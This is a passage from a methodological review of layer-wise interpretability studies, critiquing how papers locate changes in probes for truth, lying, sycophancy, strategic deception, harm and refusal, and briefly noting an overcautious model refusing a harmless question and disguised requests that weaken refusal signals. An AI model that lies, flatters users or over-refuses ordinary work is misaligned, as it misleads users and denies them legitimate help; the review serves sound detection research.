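Shuffled-label tests show only whether a probe beats chance, so they can't distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one. Rahbar nevertheless used this control to support a claim about suddenness. He concludes that his index captures genuine transitions because the average steepness of his fitted S-curves was 113.1 with real labels and 11.8 with shuffled ones. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, ran a similar control on probes for temporal horizon (whether a text concerns the near or the distant future). Probes trained on shuffled labels scored close to 50% in all seven of their models, yet they conclude that the concept develops in a "smooth crossover". The control shows that both studies found a real signal, but it doesn't support either description of the signal's shape.

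A significant result from a standard test for a change in the mean does not distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one. *Testing for change in mean of heteroskedastic time series* (2011), for example, proves that its test detects both abrupt breaks and smooth logistic transitions in a long enough series.

Comparing neighbouring layers doesn't distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one, because with enough prompts almost any two will differ significantly. Suppose a probe classifies 10,000 prompts at two adjacent layers. For 5% of the prompts, it is right at one layer and wrong at the other, and its overall accuracy is one percentage point higher at the second layer. That gain is about 4.5 standard errors, which is highly significant, but a steady rise of one point per layer would be a gradual change.

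One solution is to decide in advance what size of change is worth reporting. As *Gradual changes in functional time series* (2024) points out, the classical null, that the mean is the same before and after some point, makes no sense for a mean that changes continuously. Bücher, Dette and Heinrichs (2020), in *Are deviations in a gradually varying mean relevant?*, replace it with

max |μ(t) − μ₀| ≤ Δ

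where μ(t) is the underlying mean at position t, μ₀ is a benchmark such as the starting value, and Δ is the largest deviation that the researcher considers unimportant. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) defines a change in a similar way. If the benchmark for the 12-layer ramp is .50 and Δ is .10, the first layer outside the permitted range is layer 5, where accuracy is .62.

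This identifies when accuracy has risen by a meaningful amount, but not whether it rose suddenly. To test that, a researcher could apply the threshold to the rise between adjacent layers. The largest rise is .03 in the ramp and .27 in the earlier example with a sudden change after layer 5, so a threshold of .10 would separate them.

Another way to tell the two apart is to test the detector on simulated gradual curves. The researcher fits a smooth curve to the data, then resamples the prompts and subtracts the original average curve from the resampled one. The difference is sampling noise with the right correlation between layers, and adding it to the smooth curve gives a simulated curve without a jump. Running the detector on 1,000 such curves shows how much a break improves the fit when the true rise is gradual. To count as evidence of an abrupt change, the improvement on the real data should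 be larger than in at least 95% of the simulations.

The smooth curve needs a limit on its steepness, because a steep enough S-curve can imitate a jump. The limit could be, for example, that the rise from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes at least four layers. Setting a limit also makes the null hypothesis concrete.

### Comparing shapes

Researchers can also fit several shapes to the same curve and penalise the more flexible ones. A straight line has two adjustable numbers (a starting level and a slope) and a step has three (two levels and a position). A bent line has four, and so does an S-curve with two levels, a midpoint and a width. If the noise has a known standard deviation σ, one common score is

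squared error/σ² + p log L

where p is the number of adjustable numbers and L the number of layers. The shape with the lowest score wins. The table compares a line and a step on the two 12-layer examples, with σ = 0.01.

| Fitted shape | Ramp: error | Ramp: score | Sudden rise: error | Sudden rise: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 5 | 0.0637 | 642 |
| Step | 0.0315 | 322 | 0.0009 | 17 |

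The correct shape scores much better in both cases. But the line still explains 75% of the variation in the sudden rise, and the step explains almost the same share in the ramp. A good fit by one shape is therefore weak evidence for that shape unless the alternatives fit worse.

A step is harder to distinguish from a steep S-curve. With a small enough width, an S-curve can match any step, so it never fits worse, and the step can score better only because the S-curve is penalised for its extra parameter. Rahbar compares a line, an S-curve and a step using a related score. Unless the step scores at least four points better than the S-curve, he treats the data as consistent with both a gradual and an abrupt transition.

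### How wide is the transition?

Because data from separate layers can't show that a transition has no width at all, it is more informative to estimate the width and give an interval for it. For an S-curve

y = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + e^(−β(l − l₀)))

where l₀ is the midpoint and β the steepness, the curve rises from 10% to 90% of its range over 4.39/β layers. In the example with the sudden rise, accuracy goes from about .50 to .80. If that rise were two layers wide and centred between layers 5 and 6, those layers would be a quarter and three quarters of the way up, with accuracies of .575 and .725. The measured values are .52 and .79. With noise of 0.01, they rule out a width of two layers.

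Widths below one layer are mostly guesswork. At a steepness of β = 10, a curve centred midway between two layers already rises from 1% to 99% of its range between them, so much higher values of β fit the same measurements almost equally well. Rahbar's average steepness for ordinary transformers is 130, which his formula converts to a width of 0.03 layers. Even the shuffled-label average of 11.8 corresponds to a width of only 0.37 layers. Noise can produce very steep fits, and he reports that most fits that reached his upper limit of 300 came from heavily corrupted inputs, on which the probes performed near chance.

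Averaging steepness can also mislead. Rahbar lists an average steepness of 204 for Gemma 2 2B, which would mean a transition width of 0.02 layers, but lists the width as 3.8 layers. A mixture of very steep and shallow fits could explain the mismatch. For example, two fits with steepnesses of 300 and 1 have an average steepness of about 150, which would mean a width of 0.03 layers, but their actual widths average 2.2 layers.

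Gupta and Shenk instead report ξ = 1/β and its error. They fitted an S-curve to the gap between the average projections of long-horizon and short-horizon prompts onto the probe's direction.

| Model | Layers | Midpoint (layer) | ξ (layers) | Relative error of ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 22.4 | 2.83 | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 29.5 | 3.47 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 87.7 | 5.79 | 48% |
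| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 46.3 | 6.14 | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 737.5 | 123.31 | 16,800% |
| Gemma2-2B | 26 | 99.3 | 6.72 | 64% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 210.0 | 18.42 | 168% |

In five of the seven models, the midpoint lies beyond the last layer, with an uncertainty of 10,000 layers or more. Gupta and Shenk call these midpoints unconstrained extrapolations and describe Llama's curve as a nearly straight ramp with no crossover to locate. Even in Qwen3-1.7B, the best case, the rise from 10% to 90% would take about 12 layers and end just past the output.

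They consider ξ more reliable than the midpoint and report that the transition broadens with size in the Qwen3 family. This trend is uncertain because, given the errors, only the smallest and largest models clearly differ. When the midpoint is far beyond the last layer, the layers cover only the early part of the S-curve, which is almost exponential. ξ then describes a growth rate, and a value of 5.79 means that the gap grows by about 19% per layer. The gap is a raw projection, and activations in these models grow by a factor of 10 to 100 across the layers, so much of the apparent transition may be growth in activation length.

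Gupta and Shenk identify an apparent critical point in another of their measures as an artefact of the same growth. That measure, susceptibility, is proportional to the variance of the projections and reached a million or more at 83% to 97% of the depth. A related measure that doesn't depend on scale peaked in the middle of the network and then declined, and the standardised distance between the classes peaked in the first third.

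### Jumps and bends

A concept can start to build up at a specific layer without appearing there all at once. In *Inference for Multiple Change-points in Piecewise Locally Stationary Time Series*, Ng, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish jumps, where the underlying curve is discontinuous, from kinks, where the curve is continuous but its slope changes abruptly. Their method estimates the number, positions and types of change points in a series that also varies smoothly, and gives a confidence interval for each position. The estimated positions of jumps and kinks follow different distributions, so an interval designed for one type may be wrong for the other.

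The position of a kink is usually harder to estimate than the position of a jump. If accuracy stays at .50 until layer 10 and then rises by .02 per layer, moving the kink by one layer changes no fitted value by more than .02, whereas moving a jump from .50 to .80 by one layer changes one fitted value by .30. According to *Detecting linear trend changes in data sequences* (2019), whose method finds both kinks and jumps, a small change of slope also has to be further from neighbouring changes to be detectable. Two such changes may not both be detectable in a model with 32 layers.

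Assuming a constant level within each segment can also produce too many change points. Ng and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of earthquake data in which a model with constant segments did this, while one that allowed gradual variation within segments fitted much better. Their own procedure models each value of a time series from the values before it, which would be hard to do with a few dozen layers, but the distinction between jumps and kinks is easy to apply to layers.

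A bent-line fit is simple enough for a depth curve. Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, use one to study how image classifiers improve as people label more training examples:

y = a + bt + γ₁ max(0, t − τ₁) + γ₂ max(0, t − τ₂) + …

Each γ is a change of slope at position τ, and the Bayesian information criterion determines how many changes to include. A point counts as a transition only if at least two of the measures change slope near it and the measure with the highest standardised value also changes there.

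### Averages hide jumps, and thresholds create them

An average over prompts can change gradually across layers even when the score for each prompt changes abruptly. Suppose ten prompts each have a score that flips from 0 to 1, the first at layer 5, the second at layer 6, and so on up to layer 14. Over these layers the average rises by exactly 0.1 per layer, so a straight line describes it correctly even though every prompt's score jumps. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar problem in training, where a model may acquire separate abilities abruptly while its overall loss declines smoothly. It notes that a smooth loss curve therefore isn't evidence against a transition.

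To find out which description is right, researchers can fit the shapes to each prompt's curve separately. If single prompts are too noisy, researchers can align the curves at each prompt's steepest rise before averaging them. But pure noise also has a steepest rise, so aligning noisy curves this way creates a jump in the average. One way to avoid this is to locate the rise using one version of each prompt, then align the curves from a paraphrase at that location and average them.

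If prompts flip one by one, their scores at a layer in the middle of the transition form two clusters, whereas if all prompts shift together, the scores form a single cluster that moves from layer to layer. Tests for clusters can disagree. When Gupta and Shenk pooled the scores of short-horizon and long-horizon prompts, one test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster at every layer in every model, but a coefficient based on the shape of the distribution never exceeded about 0.23, far below the 0.555 that would indicate two clusters.

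Gupta and Shenk consider this disagreement their clearest evidence for a smooth crossover, and attribute it to the large spread within each class. But that explanation is hard to reconcile with the class means they report, which are about five standard deviations apart. An equal mix of two normal distributions that far apart would have two obvious peaks. The test also concerned the separation between two classes, so even a clear result would not have shown whether individual prompts flip.

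Thresholds can make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose a fixed probe counts a prompt as deceptive if its score is above zero, and the average score of deceptive prompts rises by 0.1 per layer, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between prompts. If the scores are normally distributed, the share of these prompts counted as deceptive rises from about 2% at the layer where the average is −0.1 to about 98% two layers later, even though the average rises at a constant rate.

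| Layer | Average score | Share above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.15 | 0.1% |
| 10 | −0.05 | 16% |
| 11 | 0.05 | 84% |
| 12 | 0.15 | 99.9% |

The scores move by the same amount at every layer, but the detection rate rises from 16% to 84% between layers 10 and 11. Rahbar cites earlier research that traced many apparent jumps in model ability to the choice of metric, and says that continuous probe metrics address this problem. But his curves show probe accuracy, which counts each example as either right or wrong. Plotting the scores next to the accuracy would show whether the scores also jump before the threshold is applied.

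### Rules that always return a boundary

Some published boundaries come from a selection rule that would find boundaries in any data. *When Shallow Wins* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 500 school mathematics problems. It measured the average length of the activations at each layer and called a layer a "reasoning hop" if the change from the previous layer was at or above the 75th percentile of all such changes. A 28-layer model has 27 changes between adjacent layers, so the rule always selects seven unless there are ties.

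The study reports seven hops when the model answers directly, seven when it writes out its reasoning, and seven in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which has the same number of layers. Sahoo and colleagues treat the match between the two ways of answering as part of their evidence that written reasoning improves accuracy without deepening the computation, but the rule would give the same match for any two sets of activations.

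They justify the rule by arguing that large shifts in activation mark transitions in the computation, and that a model that reasons faithfully should have more of them on problems with more steps. They therefore score how well the number of hops matches the expected number of steps. But the number of hops is fixed, so the score depends only on the expected number of steps. It is about 0.46 for any two-step problem and 1 for any seven-step problem. They acknowledge that their metrics are empirically motivated and lack formal guarantees.

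The positions of the hops can vary, but they appear to follow the growth in activation length. All seven are in layers 20 to 28, where the activations grow fastest. But when Sahoo and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time, accuracy fell most for the middle layers, especially layers 6 to 9. A percentile rule can still produce a useful shortlist of layers for such experiments, as long as nobody treats the length of the list as a finding.

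*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* uses a rule that places exactly one boundary in each half of the network. The study trains a lens for each layer, a linear map that corrects the activation so that the model's output head can predict the next token from it. It then measures how similar the most strongly corrected directions are at adjacent layers. This similarity rises in early layers, stays nearly level through the middle and falls towards the end. The study smooths the similarity curve, splits it at the middle layer and draws a straight line between the endpoints of each half. The boundary in each half is the layer where the curve is furthest from the line.

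This construction can't find two changes in the same half, and it returns two boundaries even for a smooth hump. If similarity declined with the square of the distance from the middle, the boundaries would divide the depth into phases of 25%, 50% and 25%. If it declined with the cube, the phases would be 21%, 58% and 21%. The phases in the study's eight models average 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2%, so a curve with no jump or kink can reproduce the reported proportions almost exactly.

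The study defends its rule on the grounds that the method needs no derivatives and tolerates small irregularities, and that the boundaries stay in similar places when the number of directions changes. It also reports that smooth single-peaked curves fit the similarity profiles well, with R² of at least 0.9 for most models. This fit supports describing the profiles as a rise, a plateau and a fall, but it also suggests that they can be described without breaks, because the fitted curves contain none.

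Comparing models of different depths gives better evidence. In the Qwen2.5 family, each additional layer moves the second boundary one layer later, while the first hardly moves, so nearly all the extra layers belong to the middle phase. A hump that simply stretched with depth would not do this. The pattern is weaker in the OLMo2 family, where about 62% of the extra layers belong to that phase.

Other measurements also differ between the phases. For example, the updates that layers add to the residual stream become up to ten times larger in the last phase. These results support a real difference between early, middle and late layers, but not a sudden switch at either boundary. In all eight models, the share of positions where the lens's top candidate matches the model's final choice rises continuously through all three phases.

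## Where representations of truth and deception change

Most studies of deception across a model's layers ask the model whether simple factual statements are true, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to lie.

### Rotation of the truth direction

Yang and colleagues measured the rotation of the truth directions, from nearly parallel to nearly opposite, mainly in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They used one fixed system prompt for the honest condition and wrote 156 prompts for the lying condition, so the result doesn't depend on the wording of a single lying prompt.

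In Llama, the cosine similarity between the two directions begins to drop below 1 around layer 9, just over a quarter of the way through the model. Yang and colleagues describe a two-stage process in which the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to fit the instruction. OLMo followed the instruction to lie less reliably, and its rotation was noisier.

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) had reported a similar reversal in Llama-2-70B-chat, an 80-layer model. In many early and middle layers, probes trained under one instruction also worked under the other, with accuracies of up to 90%. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many transferred probes fell as low as 10%. This is far below chance, so the probes still detected the distinction but with the sign reversed. The study suggests that the model estimates whether the statement is true, then negates the result around layers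 19 to 23.

If a model answers "False" to true statements and "True" to false ones, some reversal is almost unavoidable by the last layer, because the activations that produce its answers must differ between true and false statements in the opposite way from an honest model's. It is more informative to find the layer where the reversal begins.

The rotation can also occur without deception. Yang and colleagues gave Llama a puzzle in which Alice and Bob face each other across a table with a plant on Alice's left. When they asked about Bob's point of view, the direction that separates left from right rotated in much the same way. A rotation therefore seems to show that the model is converting one answer into another, which both lying and many honest tasks require.

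### A score that noise can raise

To summarise each curve in one number, Yang and colleagues take the largest drop in cosine similarity from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half:

r = max (cᵢ − cⱼ), with i in the first half and j in the second

where cᵢ is the cosine similarity at layer i. In a 32-layer model this picks the largest of 256 differences, so noise inflates it. If the true cosine similarity were constant and each layer had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, r would average about 0.35. That is too small to explain the average of 1.447 for lying, but it would matter for weaker effects. The score also measures only how far the similarity fell. The figure of layer 9 comes from reading the plotted curves.

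Yang and colleagues tested the score by shuffling the true and false labels 10,000 times and recalculating r, including the search for the largest drop.

| Task | Prompts | Average r | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | < 0.0001 |
| Spatial reasoning | 20 | 1.402 | < 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

In the sycophancy task, the prompt tells the model to agree with a user who holds a false opinion. Yang and colleagues report that the truth direction rotates here too, but 63% of the shuffled datasets gave a score at least as high. The hallucination task, a negative control, compares questions the model reliably answers correctly with questions it usually gets wrong. The prompt doesn't instruct the model to change its answer, so the direction shouldn't rotate, yet the score is significant. Yang and colleagues argue that cosine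 similarity means little here because the wrong answers don't lie along a single direction, and their plots show no consistent turn. They may well be right, but then a significant score isn't enough to establish a rotation.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared the directions for lying and sycophancy in late layers of six models and found cosine similarities between 0.437 and 0.728. When the labels were shuffled 500 times, the 95th percentile of similarity was between 0.30 and 0.50, depending on the model. That is far above the near-zero similarity expected of random vectors with thousands of dimensions, probably because activations vary mostly along a small number of directions. Every model's similarity was above its own 95th percentile, though Llama-3.1-8B's was only narrowly so, at 0.437 against 0.38. The comparison supports an overlap between the two behaviours in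 late layers, but it doesn't show where the overlap begins.

### Single responses and attention heads

The rotation describes averages over many statements. To study single responses, Yang and colleagues projected each one's activations at every layer onto three directions, which separate true from false statements, honest from lying instructions, and successful from failed attempts to lie. Failed lies resembled successful ones along the second direction and honest answers along the third, so the activations carried separate information about whether the model was told to lie and whether it succeeded.

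A classifier using these projections from all layers distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for chance. Accuracy was 77% on system prompts it had not seen in training, so its success depended partly, but not mostly, on the wording of the prompts.

In three example responses, the paths through the layers also began to separate at around layer 9, which Yang and colleagues note is about where the rotation starts. This match is weak confirmation because both observations come from plots of the same model's activations on the same task.

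In the patching experiment, Yang and colleagues copied attention-head activity from lying runs into honest ones, using 20 lying prompts with up to 100 examples each. They measured the change in the gap between the logits for "True" and "False". Most single heads had little or no effect, and the most influential were in layers 13 to 15. Replacing a handful of heads together recovered most of the effect on the answer, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on the answer or the rotation.

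Yang and colleagues infer only that the rotation and the lie have a common cause. The heads in layers 13 to 15 can't cause a divergence that starts around layer 9, because a head can influence only its own layer and later ones. Rotation also doesn't guarantee a lie. When the model failed to lie as instructed, the average score was lower but still 1.03, although this figure covers only six prompts.

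### When the answer becomes readable

Long and colleagues trained their probes to predict the model's "True" or "False" answer on the same Llama model and on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. According to the main text, accuracy peaks near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. But in the detailed results in the appendix, it peaks at layers 15 to 21 in Llama and 21 to 29 in Gemma, depending on the instruction (truthful, neutral or deceptive) and the type of probe. The Gemma results stop at layer 32 of 42, so the true peak could be later.

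The peak is hard to locate because accuracy barely changes once it has risen. With the more accurate type of probe and truthful instructions, accuracy in Llama stayed between 81.3% and 83.6% from layer 16 to the last layer. The accumulation depth, the layer by which 90% of the gain in accuracy has occurred, is more stable. The table lists accumulation depths calculated from the published accuracies for that type of probe.

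| Model | Instruction | Peak layer | Accumulation depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Truthful | 17 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Neutral | 16 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Deceptive | 15 | 14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Truthful | 26 | 21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Neutral | 26 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Deceptive | 24 | 21 |

By this measure, the answer is readable by 44% to 50% of the depth in Llama and 48% to 50% in Gemma. The instruction makes little difference to this depth. Accuracy also appears to rise gradually. Under truthful instructions, it climbed in Llama from 53% at layer 8 to 83% at layer 16, and no single layer added more than nine percentage points.

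The divergence at layer 9 may have another explanation. These probes were only 53% to 59% accurate in Llama at that layer, so information about the answer was just starting to appear. Yang and colleagues used the same statements in both conditions, so any accidental difference in wording between the true and false statements would shift both truth directions the same way. This could keep the directions parallel in early layers even if the model had not yet retrieved any facts. The similarity might then start to fall when information about truth begins to affect the directions more than wording does, rather than when the model starts to alter a fact it has already retrieved. Testing this would require estimating the truth direction under honest instructions from one set of statements and the direction under lying instructions from a different set.

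In Llama, the overlap between active sparse features falls steeply at layers 10 to 16, which matches the rise in probe accuracy. For Gemma, the main text puts the greatest change at layer 21, while the appendix describes strong shifts between layers 16 and 32 and elsewhere singles out layer 16. This range is too wide to support or contradict the probe results.

The feature overlap also reflects the instruction to deceive more than successful deception. On two collections of varied factual claims, Gemma gave the correct answer about 43% of the time when instructed to deceive, so many of its "deceptive" activations preceded true answers. Llama complied more often, answering correctly 30% to 36% of the time on the same collections.

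Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal survives the deceptive instruction and that the lie comes from a late change in which word the model selects. Their probes can't establish this, because they trained a new probe for each instruction and layer, and each new probe can fit the representation however it has been rotated. The curve from Yang and colleagues, in the same Llama model, suggests that the change starts well before the late layers.

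### Arguments and fine-tuned models

Researchers can also probe for deception in text that the model has already written. Boxo and colleagues had six models write arguments for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained probes on the final token of each argument. Four were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two were versions that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. Probe accuracy peaked about two thirds of the way through the network, though this location comes from a plot and has no uncertainty interval. In the smallest models, probes on even the best layers did little better than guessing, so the locations of their peaks mean little.

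Boxo and colleagues also checked whether a single direction carries the information about deception. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter one. A depth curve that follows one deception direction could therefore miss changes in many others.

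Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, produced dishonesty by training instead of prompting. For each of five models, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy on correct answers and another on plausible but wrong ones, then trained probes to distinguish the two copies' activations. AUROC reached 1 at layer 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 2 in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, and layer 3 in Gemma-2-9B. It rose gradually only in Pythia-1.4B, the smallest model, reaching 0.9997 at layer 23.

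A second measure, the Fisher separation ratio, suggests slow consolidation in all five models. It compares the distance between the two classes with the spread inside them, and it grew with depth, reaching 767 at the last layer of Gemma-2-9B. A change-point detector would probably place a break near the input on the AUROC curve, which has no room to rise after that, but might find only a gradual increase on the Fisher curve.

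It is doubtful that either curve describes dishonesty. Zolfaghari also fine-tuned two copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes could tell the two copies apart with an AUROC of about 0.99 or more from layer 1 onwards. Fine-tuning alone therefore leaves a trace that is detectable in the earliest layers. This trace was nearly perpendicular to the supposed honesty direction, which Zolfaghari treats as some evidence that the two differ. But traces from two unrelated rounds of fine-tuning could also be perpendicular, so the honesty direction might still be largely a trace of the fine-tuning that produced it.

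When Zolfaghari tested the probes on reworded questions, AUROC dropped from almost 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59. A probe that detected a general representation of dishonesty should have worked on these questions too.

### Proposed stages of lying

*Deception and Jailbreak Sequence*, a post on the LessWrong forum, proposes that instructed lying passes through three stages. It locates them in Llama-2-7B-chat, a 32-layer model, mostly by plotting activations along the two directions in which they vary most:

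1. At layers 8 to 9, prompts with honest and lying instructions form separate clusters.
2. At layers 13 to 14, true and false statements separate.
3. From layers 13 to 15, the two truth directions begin to rotate apart, and they are opposite by about layer 19.

The post supports the first two stages with plots of the raw distance between groups. Raw distance grows with activation norm, so a sudden increase at layer 8 would be more convincing if the distances were scaled by that norm. The second and third stages also begin at almost the same layer, which makes it hard to tell whether the model separates true from false before it starts to reverse them.

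According to the post, the stages recur across 15 models from several families, with small models as an exception. In Qwen-1.8B-chat, the truth directions stayed almost parallel through the last layer, and the model never lied. The post suggests that the angle between the directions at the last layer could predict whether a model can lie. However, the experiments used only one lying prompt, and the last layer is so close to the output that measuring the angle there may add little to reading the answer.

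### How far the studies agree

| Study | Model | Change | Layers | Relative depth | Source of location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Truth directions start to diverge | 9 | 0.28 | Plot |
| *Localizing Lying in Llama* | Llama-2-70B | Truth directions reverse | 19–23 | 0.24–0.29 | Plot |
| *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence* | Llama-2-7B | Truth directions rotate | 13–19 | 0.41–0.59 | Plot |
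| Long and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Sparse features shift | 10–16 | 0.31–0.50 | Plot |
| Long and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Answer becomes readable | 14–16 | 0.44–0.50 | 90% of gain |
| Long and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Answer becomes readable | 20–21 | 0.48–0.50 | 90% of gain |
| Boxo and colleagues | Six models | Probe accuracy peaks | Varies | About 0.67 | Plot |
| Zolfaghari | Four larger models | Fine-tuned copies become separable | 1–3 | 0.03–0.08 | First AUROC of 1 |

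All three studies of truth directions report a reversal, but at different depths. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of layers, yet the reported start differs by at least four layers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the reversal ends at about the same relative depth where it begins in Llama-3.1-8B. Different criteria may explain part of this, since the first visible dip in a cosine curve will usually come earlier than a turn that is obvious in a two-dimensional plot.

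The layer at which truth and deception become readable depends at least as much on the criterion as on the model. Boxo and colleagues' peak, at two thirds of the depth, is about as late as some of the peaks for Gemma (layer 29 of 42, a relative depth of 0.69). It is better compared with those peaks than with the halfway point in Long and colleagues' data, which looks much earlier. The early layers in Zolfaghari's study concern a different question, since those probes compare two sets of weights.

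None of the locations in the table has a confidence interval or a false detection rate. The p-values from Yang and colleagues are for the size of the drop, and the standard deviations from Long and colleagues are for accuracy at each layer. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) measures how well probes separate harmful from safe statements in four successive bands of layers. It gives 95% intervals for the average score in each band, but not for the boundaries between bands.

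Yang and colleagues have a separate curve for each lying prompt, so they could calculate an interval with little extra work. They could resample prompts and statements together and record where the similarity first falls below a threshold fixed in advance. Applying the same rule to a flat comparison curve, such as one between two honest prompts with different wording, would show how often it produces a false positive.

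Other studies choose layers without looking for a change. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) steers layers 10 to 15 because, at those layers, the activations for all 200 pairs of lying and truthful prompts differed in the expected direction. The study derived that direction from the same 200 pairs, so the perfect agreement partly reflects fit to those pairs. This method is a reasonable way to shortlist layers for steering, but it doesn't show that lying begins at layer 10.

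### Instructed and strategic deception

In nearly all of these experiments, the model lies because a prompt tells it to, so a probe may detect the instruction rather than an intention to mislead. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception. Zolfaghari uses the term "synthetic dishonesty" and does not claim that the fine-tuned models know the right answer and suppress it.

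Yang and colleagues tested more natural cases by giving models a role and an incentive, such as a car salesman who wants to make a sale, without telling them to lie. The truth directions rotated here too. A classifier trained on instructed lying was 68% accurate on these cases, compared with 82% for one trained on the role-play, so the two kinds of lying share only some structure. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, also trained probes on contrasting instructions and simple role-play and tested them in more realistic settings. Zolfaghari, reviewing this research, concludes that such probes transfer well to some kinds of deception and perform near chance on others.

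Much less evidence exists about which layers are involved when deception is the model's own choice. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) studied inconsistent answers to ordinary questions and reports that deceptive behaviour appears as early as layer 11, because a plot of that layer contains many points marked as deceptive. But the points are marked according to the model's final answers, so a plot of any layer would contain the same number of them. The better evidence is that these points gather in one cluster as the questions get harder. This happened only in models that often gave inconsistent answers, and the study doesn't establish the first layer at which the cluster forms.

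*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) locates uninstructed deception and gives 95% intervals, but the locations are sentences in the model's written reasoning, not layers.

Glover's blog post *Caught and Corrected* comes closest to locating self-chosen deception by layer. Glover took the difference in mean activations between deceptive and honest answers in three Gemma-3 models and Llama-3.3-70B. The resulting directions separated the two kinds of answer with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97. Adding them during generation raised the share of honest answers from at most 7% to at least 77%, even when the models were explicitly told to keep deceiving. Deception could be detected in 17 to 60 layers, depending on the model, but steering worked in only 3 to 9 of them.

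## Where representations of harm, refusal and user intent change

A model's activations may carry information about whether a request's content is harmful, what the user wants to achieve, and whether the model will refuse. Harmful content, harmful intent and refusal usually occur together, but not always. A crime novelist may ask how a poison works with a harmless aim, and an overcautious model may refuse a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

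Zhao and colleagues found that a model can internally classify an instruction as harmless and still refuse it. In their steering experiments, adding the harmfulness direction could make a model classify harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's classification.

Representations of harm, user intent and refusal are likely to appear at different depths. Harm often shows in single words, so a probe may detect it in the earliest layers. The user's intent depends on how the parts of a request fit together, which the model has to compute through attention. Refusal depends on both harm and intent, and is needed only when the model generates the first words of its reply. Measured locations can also differ for reasons unrelated to this order, such as differences in signal strength or token position.

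User intent is the hardest of the three to study. Most research on "harmful intent" labels whole prompts as harmful or benign, so it studies the harmfulness of the prompt rather than the user's intent. No published study appears to track harm, refusal and user intent across the layers of one model on the same prompts, but several recent studies try to separate harm from refusal.

### Refusal directions without refusal labels

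Some "refusal directions" are computed from data that doesn't record whether the model refused. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, takes the difference in mean activation between 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts at the last token, at three layers fixed in advance (36%, 62.5% and 75% of the depth). Such a direction may work well for steering, but its depth curve can't show where refusal begins, because recognising harm alone would produce the same difference.

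The best-known curve for this question has the same problem. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a harm direction with a refusal direction at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Their plot shows the cosine similarity between the two peaking around layer 12 and then falling through layers 20 to 28. But both directions contrast the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, the harm direction at the last token of the instruction and the refusal direction at a formatting token after it. Strictly, then, the curve shows how differently the model represents harmful prompts at those two positions.

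Directions from the model's responses give better evidence because Chua and colleagues obtained the refusal direction by contrasting refusals with harmful answers, and the harm direction by contrasting harmful answers with benign ones. At layer 12, the directions from prompts and responses were all close together. At layer 27, directions for the same concept stayed aligned across prompts and responses, while those for different concepts were almost perpendicular. Also at layer 27, one kind of disguised request weakened the refusal signal but not the harm signal, another did the reverse, and a third weakened both.

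These results support a separation in late layers, but the exact layers depend partly on a limit in the search. Chua and colleagues chose layers for fine-tuning by scoring how clearly the concepts separate at each one, excluding roughly the first and last four layers. They trained layers 25 to 28 in Llama and layers 21 to 24 in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, which are the last four eligible layers in each model. If separation kept growing towards the output, this method would select the last four eligible layers in any model.

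A harm direction taken from the last token of the instruction may also reflect which token that is rather than harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models from 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the identity of that token explained the projections onto the harm direction. The study therefore stopped using the direction as a comparison for refusal.

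### A middle-layer signal and a late one

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, used the model's behaviour to define refusal. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model with 19 layers (numbered 0 to 18), in English and five Indian languages. Their harm direction contrasts malicious prompts with matched benign ones, and their refusal direction contrasts responses in which the model refused with those in which it complied.

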